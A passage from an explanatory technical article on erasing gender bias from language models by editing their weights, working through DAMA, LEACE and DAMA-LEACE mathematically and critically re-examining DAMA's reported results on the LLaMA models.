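This is the condition for a least-squares fit, so a fully trained matrix is a least-squares map in a limited sense. Its targets depend on the matrix itself and on the rest of the model, and the fit covers all the training text instead of a few thousand prompts about professions. Training also normally stops before reaching an exact minimum.

The theorem's formula also requires the inverse of $UU^\top$, which exists only if the keys span the whole key space. This takes at least as many keys as each key has entries. Limisiewicz et al. (2025) used 2,409 stereotypical prompts, made from 219 professions and 11 templates. In a 7B model, each key has more entries than the residual stream, which has 4,096, so 2,409 keys cannot span the space. DAMA still runs because it never computes the inverse, but the theorem's formula does not apply to those keys.

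### Effects on other associations

Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that the projection removes the stereotype "without affecting other correlations stored by the MLP layer" (MLP is another name for the feed-forward layer). The theorem does not support this. If $UU^\top$ is invertible, the keys span the whole key space, so every possible input $x$ is a combination of them:

$$x = \sum_j a_ju_j, \qquad \hat{W}x = \sum_j a_j\hat{W}u_j.$$

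Every term on the right is perpendicular to $C$, so $\hat{W}x$ is too. The paper states the constraint only for the stereotypical prompts, but it holds for every input to the layer. The last step of the paper's proof shows this for an arbitrary vector $x$.

If the keys do not span the space, a matrix could satisfy the constraint by producing outputs with no component in $C$ for the given keys, while keeping its old outputs for keys perpendicular to all of them. DAMA does not do this, because multiplying by $P$ on the left removes the component in $C$ from the output for every key.

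An association therefore survives unchanged only if its value has no component in $C$. Suppose the toy layer's key for "king" is $(2, 1)$. The edit changes the output from $(4, 1, 3)$ to $(1.5, -1.5, 3)$. If the deleted direction promotes "he", the edit removes the factual association between "king" and "he" along with the stereotypical one.

The theorem minimises error only over the given keys, and DAMA's training prompts leave out professions with a factual gender, so the minimised error does not include this loss.

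### LEACE

DAMA's constraint is stricter than removing a correlation requires. It deletes everything the layer writes in $C$, including what it writes equally for men and women. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the edited vector be uncorrelated with the concept.

Let $x$ be a vector inside the model, and let $z$ be 1 for male examples and 0 for female ones. If a share $p$ of the examples are male and the two groups have averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, the covariance is

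$$\operatorname{Cov}(x, z) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The covariance is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. This condition is equivalent to linear guardedness, which means that no predictor of the form $a^\top x + b$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The equivalence holds for every convex loss, including squared error and logistic loss.

The proof has two directions. First, suppose the averages are equal. Any linear predictor then has the same average output $t$ in both groups. By Jensen's inequality, the average convex loss of varying predictions is at least the loss of their average, so always guessing $t$ is at least as good in each group. Now suppose the averages differ. A linear regression of $z$ on $x$ then has a lower squared error than a constant guess, so $x$ is not guarded.

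Many edits make the averages equal. Mean Projection does so by deleting the direction between them. LEACE is the edit with the smallest expected squared change, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. If $x$ has average $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $s = \operatorname{Cov}(x, z)$, the edit is

$$r(x) = x - \frac{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}\,s.$$

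The fraction is a single number, so LEACE moves every vector along $s$, by a different amount for each. It is equivalent to three steps:

1. Subtract the average and multiply by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This is called whitening, and it gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes all correlations between coordinates.
2. Orthogonally delete the direction that now covaries with the concept, $\Sigma^{-1/2}s$.
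3. Multiply by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ and add the average back.

The deletion is perpendicular in the whitened space, but undoing the whitening slants it, so the overall edit is an oblique projection.

This is the smallest edit because each coordinate of the change $x - r(x)$ has as little variance as it can while removing the covariance with $z$. The edited vector has zero covariance with $z$ only if the change has the original covariance $s$ with $z$. Among linear functions of $x$ with a given covariance with $z$, the one with the smallest variance is a multiple of the best linear prediction of $z$. That prediction varies with $s^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)$, the numerator of the fraction, and every coordinate of LEACE's change is a multiple of that numerator.

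The argument applies to each direction separately, so LEACE remains the smallest edit even if changes in some directions are weighted more heavily than changes in others. This is useful because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. EleutherAI, which developed LEACE, later extended the result from linear edits to any function of the vector, but a nonlinear edit cannot be merged into a weight matrix.

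### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a vector has two coordinates with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Only the first is correlated with gender:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s \propto (1,\ 0).$$

Orthogonal removal sets the first coordinate to zero, so the expected squared change is its variance, 1. For LEACE, $\Sigma^{-1}s$ is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$, and the formula gives

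$$r(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} x = (0.8x_2,\ x_2).$$

LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second. The second is uncorrelated with gender, so the prediction is too. The expected squared change is

$$E\big[(x_1 - 0.8x_2)^2\big] = 1 - 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8^2 = 0.36.$$

If the correlation were $\rho$ instead of 0.8, the change would be $1 - \rho^2$. LEACE therefore has the greatest advantage when the gendered coordinate is strongly correlated with others, and no advantage when the coordinates are uncorrelated.

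Here the whitening matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is a multiple of the matrix with rows $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, so the direction to delete in the whitened space is $(2, -1)$. Deleting it orthogonally and undoing the whitening gives the same matrix as above.

In the earlier example with the same numbers, Mean Projection deleted $(1, 0)$ and INLP deleted $(1, -0.8)$. LEACE moves each vector along $(1, 0)$ by an amount that depends on the vector's component along $(1, -0.8)$.

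The advantage holds on average but not for every vector:

| Original | Orthogonal removal | LEACE | Distance moved, orthogonal | Distance moved, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.8, −1) | 1 | 1.8 |

The last two vectors go against the usual correlation, so they are rarer than the first, and LEACE moves them further than orthogonal removal does. LEACE also lengthens the second vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. The output of a layer edited with LEACE can still have a component along $s$, and may have one for inputs where it had none before. This component is uncorrelated with gender, but it would violate DAMA's constraint.

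Both edits keep the same information, since each result depends only on $x_2$. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that fully retraining an unregularised linear model on the edited vectors gives identical predictions for LEACE and another oblique projection that deletes the same direction. The size of the change matters more inside a language model, because the later layers were trained on the unedited vectors and aren't retrained after the edit.

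### Keeping the average

LEACE subtracts the average before it measures a vector, so the edited vectors have the same average as the originals. Multiplying by a matrix alone does not have this property. Suppose the two coordinates in the example have averages of 5 and 2 instead of 0. The matrix above turns the average $(5, 2)$ into $(1.6, 2)$. This shift of 3.4 raises the expected squared change from 0.36 to

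$$0.36 + 3.4^2 = 11.92.$$

Adding the constant vector $(3.4, 0)$ after the multiplication brings the change back down to 0.36. For orthogonal removal, adding a constant would reduce the change from 26 to 1.

The constant does not affect guardedness, because shifting every vector by the same amount does not change any covariance. It is meant to keep later layers' inputs in their usual range. LLaMA's feed-forward layers have no additive constant, so an exact version of LEACE would have to add one to each edited layer, which a plain weight edit does not do.

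### The DAMA-LEACE theorem

The 2025 theorem by Limisiewicz and colleagues has the same aim as DAMA's but uses LEACE's constraint. For a random key $u$ and value $v$, it seeks

$$\min_W E\,\|Wu - v\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{Cov}(Wu, z) = 0,$$

where $z$ is now a vector that represents the stereotypical output. The theorem assumes that $u$, $v$ and $z$ all have an average of zero, so its formula needs no constant. The solution is

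$$\hat{W} = (I - M^+QM)\,W_0.$$

Here $W_0$ is again the least-squares map from keys to values, $M$ is the matrix that whitens its output, and $M^+$ undoes the whitening. The matrix $Q$ projects orthogonally onto the whitened directions that covary with $z$. The solution multiplies $W_0$ by a projection, as in DAMA's theorem, but the projection is LEACE's.

The proof starts by writing $v = W_0u - \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the key. For any matrix $A$ applied to the layer's output,

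$$E\,\|AW_0u - v\|^2 = E\,\|AW_0u - W_0u\|^2 + E\,\|\varepsilon\|^2.$$

The last term is fixed, and minimising the first is LEACE's problem for the vector $W_0u$.

This argument covers only matrices of the form $AW_0$, which edit the layer's output. The published theorem is stated for every matrix of the right shape, which is too strong when keys are longer than values, as they are in Llama models. For a counterexample, let a key have two uncorrelated entries, $u_1$ and $u_2$, each with variance 1. Let the value be $v = u_1$ and the concept $z = u_1 + u_2$. The layer's one-dimensional output, $u_1$, is correlated with $z$, so the theorem's solution deletes it and always outputs 0, with an expected squared error of 1. The matrix $(0.5, -0.5)$ outputs $(u_1 - u_2)/2$, which is also uncorrelated with $z$ but has an expected squared error of 0.5. DAMA-LEACE is therefore the best edit of a layer's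 output, but an edit that also uses the key can be better.

The theorem also keeps the assumption that the trained matrix is the least-squares map. It requires the keys to vary in every direction of the key space, and 2,409 prompts cannot produce such keys.

Its practical benefit is that the editor no longer has to choose how many dimensions to remove, because in DAMA-LEACE that number is the rank of the covariance matrix between the layer's output and $z$. If $z$ were a single number, such as 1 for male and 0 for female, the rank would be at most one. In the theorem, $z$ instead has as many entries as the layer's output, and each must become uncorrelated with that output.

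In Llama 2 13B, the rank ranged from 316 to 804 across the 12 edited layers. The successor method, 2DAMA, exempts between 12 and 22 of these dimensions per layer. The rank must depend on how small a value the software treats as zero, as well as on the data, because a covariance estimated from noisy examples is rarely exactly zero in any direction.

### What a nonlinear predictor can still find

Zero covariance protects only against linear predictors. Suppose a single number is 0 for every woman, $-1$ for half of the men and 1 for the other half. Both groups have an average of 0, so the number is linearly guarded and LEACE leaves it unchanged. But its square is 0 for every woman and 1 for every man. Each feed-forward layer contains a nonlinear step, so the layers after an edit could compute something similar to this square.

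Recent measurements suggest that a great deal of information can survive in this way. He and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors from four image models, using celebrity photographs and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, they erased one attribute and treated the other as the task that the vectors should still support. They measured predictions by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The averages after erasure were as follows, with ranges across the four models:

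| Predictor of the erased attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new photographs | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new photographs | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row follows directly from the theorem and would be the same no matter how much nonlinear information remained. An editor who checks only that a linear classifier fails on the fitting data therefore can't tell what other predictors can do.

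The second row shows that the linear guarantee is also only approximate on new data. He and colleagues calculate that, for a strong signal, the squared size of the remaining difference between the groups grows in proportion to $d/n$ after whitening, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $n$ is the number of examples used to fit the edit. In the photograph experiment, $d$ was 768 and $n$ was roughly 90,000, a ratio below 0.01. For Llama 2 13B, $d$ is 5,120 and $n$ is 2,409 prompts, a ratio above 2. The comparison is rough, but it means that the theorem offers little assurance about professions outside the prompts, and tests on those professions are better evidence.

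In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word embeddings "debiased" by earlier methods, including that of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Words that had originally leaned towards the same gender still clustered together, so one could infer a word's former bias from its neighbours.

Deleting one gender direction does not guarantee linear guardedness, so a linear classifier might have found some of this bias too. Guardedness would still allow such clusters. It requires the male-leaning and female-leaning words to have the same average, but each group can form several clusters whose positions balance out, like the men at $-1$ and 1. INLP's embeddings passed the linear test and still had this weakness.

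An edit that uses each example's true label can even make the nonlinear problem worse, as EleutherAI warns about a version of LEACE that does this. Suppose a dataset has equally many men and women, and a feature is 1 for 80% of the men and 40% of the women, and 0 for everyone else. Shifting each group so that its average becomes 0.6 turns the men's values into 0.8 and −0.2, and the women's into 1.2 and 0.2. The averages are now equal, but each of the four values belongs to only one gender, so the feature reveals gender perfectly. Ordinary LEACE avoids this because it edits identical vectors in the same way.

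One response is to search for nonlinear signals before projecting. Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, argue that a single linear classifier misses signals that a language model uses. They extend each vector with many randomly chosen cosine functions of its entries, so that a linear classifier can detect nonlinear patterns in the original vector. They then run INLP on the longer vector and extract the part of the projector that acts on the original entries. But a matrix can remove a nonlinear signal only by deleting the dimensions that carry it. In the example with men at $-1$ and 1, the matrix would have to delete the number, along with anything else it encodes.

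### Gender differences within an occupation

Men and women can have equal averages overall but unequal averages within an occupation. He et al. prove a stronger result. If a task and a sensitive attribute are correlated, an edited vector that still has a linear signal for the task cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each task group.

Nurses and carpenters illustrate the conflict. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the carpenters are men. A linear score separates the two jobs by 1 point within each gender. Let male nurses average 0 and male carpenters 1, so that men average 0.9 overall. Linear guardedness then requires women to average 0.9 too, which forces the following scores:

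| | Nurse | Carpenter | Average for that gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Women | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Within each job, women now score 0.8 higher than men, so anyone who knows a person's job can use the score to infer their gender. The score has also become much worse at separating the jobs. The typical nurse, a woman, scores 0.8, and the typical carpenter, a man, scores 1.

He and colleagues observed both problems in hospital chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. The researchers compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which makes the averages equal within each diagnosis instead of overall:

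| AUROC on new patients | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a tube within each diagnosis, linear predictor | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a tube within each diagnosis, linear predictor or neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE preserved much more of the useful signal and hid the tube about as well, although neither method hid it from a neural network. On the photographs, TC-LEACE had a clear advantage only when the two attributes were strongly correlated. Gender and occupation often are, so erasing gender from vectors for real people's biographies should create the same conflict. Ravfogel and colleagues partly anticipated the remedy by training each INLP classifier on people in a single profession.

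### Models that choose among many words

A language model ends with a log-linear step, which computes a linear score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) ask whether a log-linear model can recover a concept after linear erasure. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it cannot do so with two output classes, but show that it sometimes can with more.

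The earlier example, with women at 0 and men at $-1$ or 1, shows how. Give three classes the scores

$$x - 0.5, \qquad 0, \qquad -x - 0.5.$$

The first class has the highest score when $x = 1$, the second when $x = 0$ and the third when $x = -1$, so the model chooses the second class for every woman and never for a man. Each score is a linear function of $x$, and none of them alone predicts gender better than a constant guess. The model's choice still reveals gender because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear operation.

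The example also shows why the two-class result needs assumptions. A model with only the first two classes would choose the first for half of the men and for no women, so choosing it would reveal that the person is a man. A real language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its choice could still depend on gender even if an editor made the final residual stream perfectly guarded.

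## Results of the first gender edit on LLaMA models

Limisiewicz and colleagues tested DAMA on all four of Meta's first LLaMA models, which range from 7 to 65 billion parameters. They released the results in 2023 and presented them in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, so the models are now several generations old. In the 7B model, the edit almost eliminated the effect of stereotypes on pronouns, but it also removed most of the factual signal. Other measures of bias changed much less, and the largest model became clearly worse at answering science questions.

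### Professions, prompts and tests

The researchers divided the professions that Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotated into two sets. The test set contains every profession with a factual score beyond ±0.25, such as "waitress", and 20% of the others. The remaining professions form the training set, which DAMA uses to find the directions to delete. The researchers also dropped the templates with gendered verbs, leaving 12 of the original 17.

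Both sets use the same templates, so the pronoun test shows whether the edit works for new professions, but not whether it works for new kinds of sentence. The researchers also used $a_s$, $b$ and perplexity in their published comparisons of settings, so the pronoun results come from a measure they used to help choose the edit. WinoBias and StereoSet are more independent tests.

The edited models were checked for damage by measuring their perplexity on Wikipedia and their accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions. OpenBookQA has 500 questions that combine science facts with common knowledge. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) covers natural science, with 1,172 questions in its Challenge set and 2,376 in its Easy set. MMLU has 14,042 questions on 57 subjects, including mathematics and law.

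### The 7B model

The table compares the original LLaMA 7B with DAMA and with two rival edits, MEMIT and LoRA:

| Measure | Original | DAMA | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical coefficient $a_s$ | 0.235 | −0.005 | 0.209 | 0.144 |
| Factual coefficient $a_f$ | 0.320 | 0.038 | 0.282 | 0.261 |
| Intercept $b$ | 0.072 | −0.006 | 0.071 | −0.040 |
| WinoBias accuracy (%) | 59.1 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 58.8 |
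| WinoBias $\Delta S$ (points) | 40.3 | 31.5 | 40.5 | 34.4 |
| WinoBias $\Delta G$ (points) | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| StereoSet *lms* | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 89.0 |
| StereoSet *ss* | 71.9 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 62.9 |
| StereoSet *icat* | 53.7 | 58.5 | 53.6 | 66.0 |
| Perplexity | 26.1 | 28.9 | 26.1 | 51.1 |
| ARC Challenge (%) | 42.2 | 41.8 | 42.7 | 37.7 |
| ARC Easy (%) | 69.1 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
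| OpenBookQA (%) | 57.2 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 45.6 |
| MMLU (%) | 30.3 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 26.6 |

For "lifeguard", with a stereotypical score of 0.6, the regression for the original model predicted that "he" would lead "she" by 21 percentage points. With the new coefficients, it predicts

$$y = -0.005 \times 0.6 - 0.006 = -0.009,$$

or a lead of about one point for "she". This matches the edited model's actual predictions after "The lifeguard laughed because", which are 10% for "she" and 9% for "he".

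Limisiewicz and colleagues ran the 7B edit with five random seeds and counted a difference as significant if it exceeded two standard deviations. The standard deviation was 0.004 for each of the three regression coefficients and 0.9 points for $\Delta S$. By this test, DAMA significantly improved every bias measure except $\Delta G$, but it also significantly worsened WinoBias accuracy, perplexity and ARC Easy. The variation across seeds measures how much chance in the editing procedure affects the results, but not how much the scores would change with different test questions. On OpenBookQA, for example, the one-point loss amounts to five questions.

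The rise in perplexity from 26.1 to 28.9 means that the geometric mean of the model's probability for the correct next token fell by about 10%. The MMLU result is less informative because the original model scored only 30.3%, and guessing on the four-option questions scores 25%. This left little room for a loss of knowledge to lower the score.

### How much of the change comes from rarer pronouns

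The pronoun difference $y$ shrinks when both pronouns become less likely, and Limisiewicz and colleagues' examples show that this happened:

| Prompt | "He", before | "She", before | "He", after | "She", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lifeguard laughed because | 26% | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| The nurse laughed because | 4% | 39% | 5% | 5% |
| The boy stayed up because | 54% | at most 5% | 9% | at most 7% |

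After "nurse", the combined probability of "she" and "he" fell from 43% to 10%. Even if their ratio had not changed, this fall would have cut the gap between them from 35 points to about 8. The edit also balanced the pronouns, since "she" went from about ten times as likely as "he" to equally likely, but the drop in $a_s$ overstates this effect.

The lost probability spread over many other words. The five most likely words after the nurse prompt had a combined probability of 66% before the edit and 37% after it, and "the" and "it" became more likely than either pronoun. Reporting the ratio of the pronouns' probabilities as well as their difference would distinguish predictions that became more balanced from those where both pronouns only became less likely.

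### MEMIT and LoRA

MEMIT, a 2023 method by Meng and colleagues, changes many stored facts at once. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and adds to each edited matrix the product of two much smaller trained matrices. Limisiewicz and colleagues applied both to the output matrices of the same nine layers as DAMA. They used the same training data for both, with the goal of predicting a randomly chosen pronoun after a stereotyped prompt.

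MEMIT barely changed any measure of bias. The researchers think this is because it alters the outputs for particular keys, so its changes for the training professions do not carry over to others, whereas a projection deletes the same directions from the output for every key. This explanation is plausible, but MEMIT's results on its training professions would be needed to confirm it, because MEMIT may have failed to change the outputs even for those.

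LoRA reduced $a_s$ by 39% and had the best *ss* and *icat* on StereoSet, but it also had the worst *lms*, almost doubled perplexity and lowered OpenBookQA accuracy by 11.6 points. Limisiewicz and colleagues attribute such damage to fine-tuning on limited data. The number of directions an edit changes does not predict this damage well. LoRA's addition to each matrix had a rank of only 8, while DAMA removed 256 directions. However, LoRA can add new content along its eight directions, as strongly as training requires, while DAMA can only remove what the matrix already contained.

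The comparison favours DAMA in one respect, because the researchers searched for numbers of layers and directions that worked well for DAMA but describe only one LoRA configuration, with a rank of 8 and a learning rate of 0.0001. A LoRA run that changed the model less might have done less damage. The results show that DAMA beat this version of LoRA on pronouns and general ability, but not that projection beats fine-tuning in general.

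### Larger models

The results for the three larger models, before and after the edit, were as follows:

| Measure | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_s$ | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.249 → 0.185 |
| $a_f$ | 0.351 → 0.222 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 0.316 → 0.251 |
| $b$ | 0.070 → 0.059 | 0.092 → 0.059 | 0.095 → 0.100 |
| WinoBias accuracy (%) | 70.5 → 66.4 | 71.0 → 63.7 | 73.3 → 71.1 |
| WinoBias $\Delta S$ (points) | 35.7 → 31.1 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 35.7 → 27.2 |
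| StereoSet *lms* | 95.2 → 94.4 | 94.7 → 94.8 | 94.9 → 92.8 |
| StereoSet *ss* | 71.4 → 68.6 | 68.4 → 65.7 | 69.5 → 67.1 |
| Perplexity | 19.8 → 21.0 | 20.5 → 19.6 | 19.5 → 20.1 |
| ARC Challenge (%) | 44.9 → 44.7 | 47.4 → 45.2 | 44.5 → 40.5 |
| ARC Easy (%) | 70.6 → 70.3 | 72.9 → 71.6 | 73.9 → 67.7 |
| OpenBookQA (%) | 55.4 → 56.2 | 59.2 → 58.2 | 59.6 → 57.2 |
| MMLU (%) | 43.3 → 43.5 | 55.7 → 56.1 | not tested |

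The edit left much more of the pronoun bias in the 65B model than in the 7B model. The predicted lead of "he" after "lifeguard" fell only from 24 points to 21, and the general lead of "he" did not shrink.

The paper concludes that DAMA leaves performance on language modelling and other tasks "almost unaffected", and that the larger models' scores do not deteriorate. This fairly describes the 13B model, apart from its loss on WinoBias, but not the 65B model, whose accuracy fell by 6.2 points on ARC Easy, 4.0 on ARC Challenge and 2.4 on OpenBookQA. The ARC Easy loss means about 147 more wrong answers out of 2,376. Sampling error on a test of that size is about one point, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the loss. However, the researchers report only one run for each larger model, and the loss may vary between runs.

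Perplexity barely reflected these losses. It rose by only 3% in the 65B model, and in the 30B model it improved while WinoBias accuracy fell from 71.0% to 63.7%. Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so damage to a skill that few tokens require can leave it almost unchanged.

### More layers, more directions and perplexity

Larger edits generally reduce pronoun bias further but raise perplexity more. For the 7B model, Limisiewicz and colleagues chose an edit that left very little pronoun bias but raised perplexity by 11%. They varied the number of directions only while editing nine layers, and the number of layers only while deleting 256 directions from each, so they left many combinations untested. Deleting fewer directions from more layers, for example, might reach the same level of bias with less damage.

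The edits to the larger models were much larger but had smaller effects. Counting each layer separately, the 7B edit deletes 9 × 256 = 2,304 directions and the 65B edit deletes 20 × 2,048 = 40,960, about 18 times as many, yet the 65B edit reduced $a_s$ by only a quarter as much. A possible reason is that a small set of professions and templates cannot yield 2,048 meaningful directions in each layer, so many of the deleted directions may have little to do with gender. Deleting them would still remove other information, which would fit the 65B model's worse results on science questions.

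The search for the 65B model was also coarse. It covered 20 to 24 layers and 32 to 2,048 directions, and the chosen setting, 20 layers and 2,048 directions, is at the edge of both ranges. A better setting may lie outside them, so the weak result does not prove that projection works poorly on large models.

### The loss of factual gender

After "The boy stayed up because", the original 7B model gave "he" a probability of 54%, and the edited model gave it 9%. A boy is male by definition, so the edit damaged the model's use of factual information about gender. The regression shows the same loss across the test professions. For example, the annotated factual scores are 1.0 for "waiter" and −0.9 for "waitress", a difference of 1.9. This difference contributes $1.9 \times 0.320 = 0.61$ to the gap between the model's pronoun predictions for the two words before the edit, but only $1.9 \times 0.038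 = 0.07$ after it.

Leaving professions with a strong factual gender out of the training set therefore did not preserve this signal. On their conference poster, Limisiewicz and colleagues report that the same layers store both kinds of gender association. The results suggest that the two signals also overlap in the deleted directions. If they used separate directions within a layer, the edit could remove one without the other.

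The next table gives the share of each effect that the edits removed. For *ss*, the effect is the distance from the ideal score of 50.

| Edit | Removed from $a_s$ | Removed from $a_f$ | Removed from $\Delta S$ | Removed from *ss* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA, 7B | about 100% | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| DAMA, 13B | 45% | 37% | 13% | 13% |
| DAMA, 30B | 60% | 50% | 26% | 15% |
| DAMA, 65B | 26% | 21% | 24% | 12% |
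| LoRA, 7B | 39% | 18% | 15% | 41% |

In all four models, the percentage drop in the factual signal was at least 80% as large as the percentage drop in the stereotypical signal. The larger models kept more factual gender information mainly because the edit removed less of both kinds of gender information from them. Part of this pattern comes from the general fall in pronoun probabilities, which shrinks both coefficients.

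LoRA separated the stereotypical and factual signals better, reducing their coefficients by 39% and 18% respectively. DAMA removed twice as much of the factual signal in the 13B model for a similar reduction in stereotypes. LoRA is a poor alternative because it damages general language ability, but its result suggests that an edit to these layers need not reduce both signals almost equally.

Zakizadeh and colleagues (2023), cited in *GKnow* (2026), found that other methods for reducing bias can also impair a model's factual gender information. Limisiewicz and colleagues later developed 2DAMA to preserve more of this information, and tested the method on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

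### Why WinoBias and StereoSet changed less

Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers contain stereotypical correlations "responsible for multiple manifestations of bias". The results support a limited version of this claim. Deleting directions found with pronoun prompts also reduced $\Delta S$ and *ss* in every model, so the three measures probably share some causes. But the 7B edit removed nearly all of the measured effect of stereotypes on pronouns, while 78% of $\Delta S$ and 88% of the excess in *ss* remained. Most of what those two tests measure must therefore come from something the edit left in place.

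DAMA's directions come from prompts where the model has to predict a pronoun. In WinoBias, the pronoun is given and the model has to choose an occupation, while in StereoSet it often has to choose an adjective, such as "soft" or "determined". A direction that makes "he" more likely is of little direct use in choosing between those words, and the associations behind them may depend on other directions, other layers or the attention matrices, which DAMA does not edit.

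In the 7B model, DAMA had a larger effect than LoRA on $a_s$ and $\Delta S$, but LoRA had a larger effect on *ss*. This would not be expected if a single underlying quantity controlled all three measures. Some of LoRA's advantage on *ss* may reflect damage to the model, since a model that guesses has an *ss* of 50. LoRA lowered *lms* from 95.5 to 89.0, as would be expected if the model guessed on 14% of the items. Guessing at that rate would lower *ss* from 71.9 to about 69, but LoRA lowered it to 62.9, so this kind of damage explains only about a third of the improvement.

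The WinoBias improvement also needs a closer look. Its pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical halves are equal in size, so the accuracy on each half is the overall accuracy plus or minus half of $\Delta S$:

| Model | Pro-stereotypical, before → after | Anti-stereotypical, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 79.3% → 73.1% | 39.0% → 41.6% |
| 13B | 88.4% → 82.0% | 52.7% → 50.9% |
| 30B | 89.0% → 77.1% | 53.0% → 50.4% |
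| 65B | 91.2% → 84.7% | 55.5% → 57.5% |

In every model, the gap narrowed mainly because accuracy fell on the sentences that match the stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that overall accuracy fell because the stereotype had helped the models answer correctly. This can explain the losses on sentences that match the stereotype. But weakening the stereotype should also have improved accuracy on the sentences that contradict it, and there the 13B and 30B models got slightly worse. The edits to those two models probably also removed something they needed to connect pronouns with people.

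Two of the paper's example sentences show both problems. In "The mechanic greets with the receptionist because he was in a good mood", the original 7B model gave the mechanic, the stereotypical answer, a probability of 51% and the receptionist 10%. After the edit, the probabilities were 20% and 19%. In the sentence about the nurse and "his shift", where the right answer is the nurse, the edit raised the probability of the wrong answer, "patient", from 41% to 56%.

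Bias measures often give conflicting results. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews research on whether bias inside a model predicts bias in the tasks it performs. Studies of word embeddings and fine-tuned models mostly found weak links, while some studies of prompting and summarisation found stronger ones. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), which describes earlier work that blamed such conflicts partly on incompatible metrics, used the same metrics before and after prompting and found that biases in pre-trained models can carry over to prompted tasks. Mismatched metrics may therefore explain some of the disagreement in DAMA's results, but balanced pronouns still don't show that a model is fair in other tasks.

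Anyone can download the edited models. In the accompanying description in *DAMA*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil call them better suited than the originals to sensitive areas such as hiring, social services and professional counselling, but advise caution because "bias is not entirely erased". None of their tests involved a hiring decision or a counselling conversation, so their recommendation assumes that the reductions in pronoun, coreference and sentence-completion bias carry over to those uses.

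## Conditions for leaving other behaviour intact

Let $P_C$ again be the orthogonal projection onto the bias subspace $C$, so that the edited matrix is $W' = W - P_CW$. For any key $u$, the edit removes

$$Wu - W'u = P_CWu$$

from the layer's output. The output stays the same exactly when $P_CWu = 0$, meaning that the layer wrote nothing in $C$ for that key. Otherwise the error is the length of $P_CWu$. In the toy layer, the "lifeguard" key $(1, 2)$ loses $(2, 2, 0)$, an error of 2.8. The "king" key $(2, 1)$ loses $(2.5, 2.5, 0)$, an error of 3.5, so the edit changes the factual output more than the stereotypical one.

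If the condition holds for every token at every edited layer, the model's prediction cannot change, because the lowest edited layer outputs the same vectors as before, the next edited layer therefore receives the same keys, and the same reasoning applies to each edited layer above. The prediction can also stay the same when the condition fails, because later layers may cancel the change or be unaffected by it. But even a small error can affect the prediction if later layers respond strongly to its direction.

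### What keeps the error small

Let $b_1, \dots, b_c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span $C$. The average squared error on ordinary text is

$$E\,\|P_CWu\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{c} E\big[(b_i^\top Wu)^2\big].$$

No term can be negative, so deleting another direction never reduces the error. If the 256 directions that DAMA deletes from each edited layer of LLaMA 7B were random, the error would typically be about a quarter of the output's length.

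Each term also depends on how large the layer's output is along that direction on unrelated text. Removing one subspace can therefore do much more damage than removing another of the same size, as ProFS showed when it deleted a direction that GPT-2 uses for its most common words. An editor can estimate the sum before changing any weights by running ordinary text through the model and recording the layer's outputs.

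Choosing a small subspace, or one with little activity, does not preserve the model's behaviour on "king" if the layer uses the same direction for "king" as for "lifeguard". The outputs for the two words are then similar along that direction, so only the keys can be used to distinguish the words.

### Limiting the edit to certain inputs

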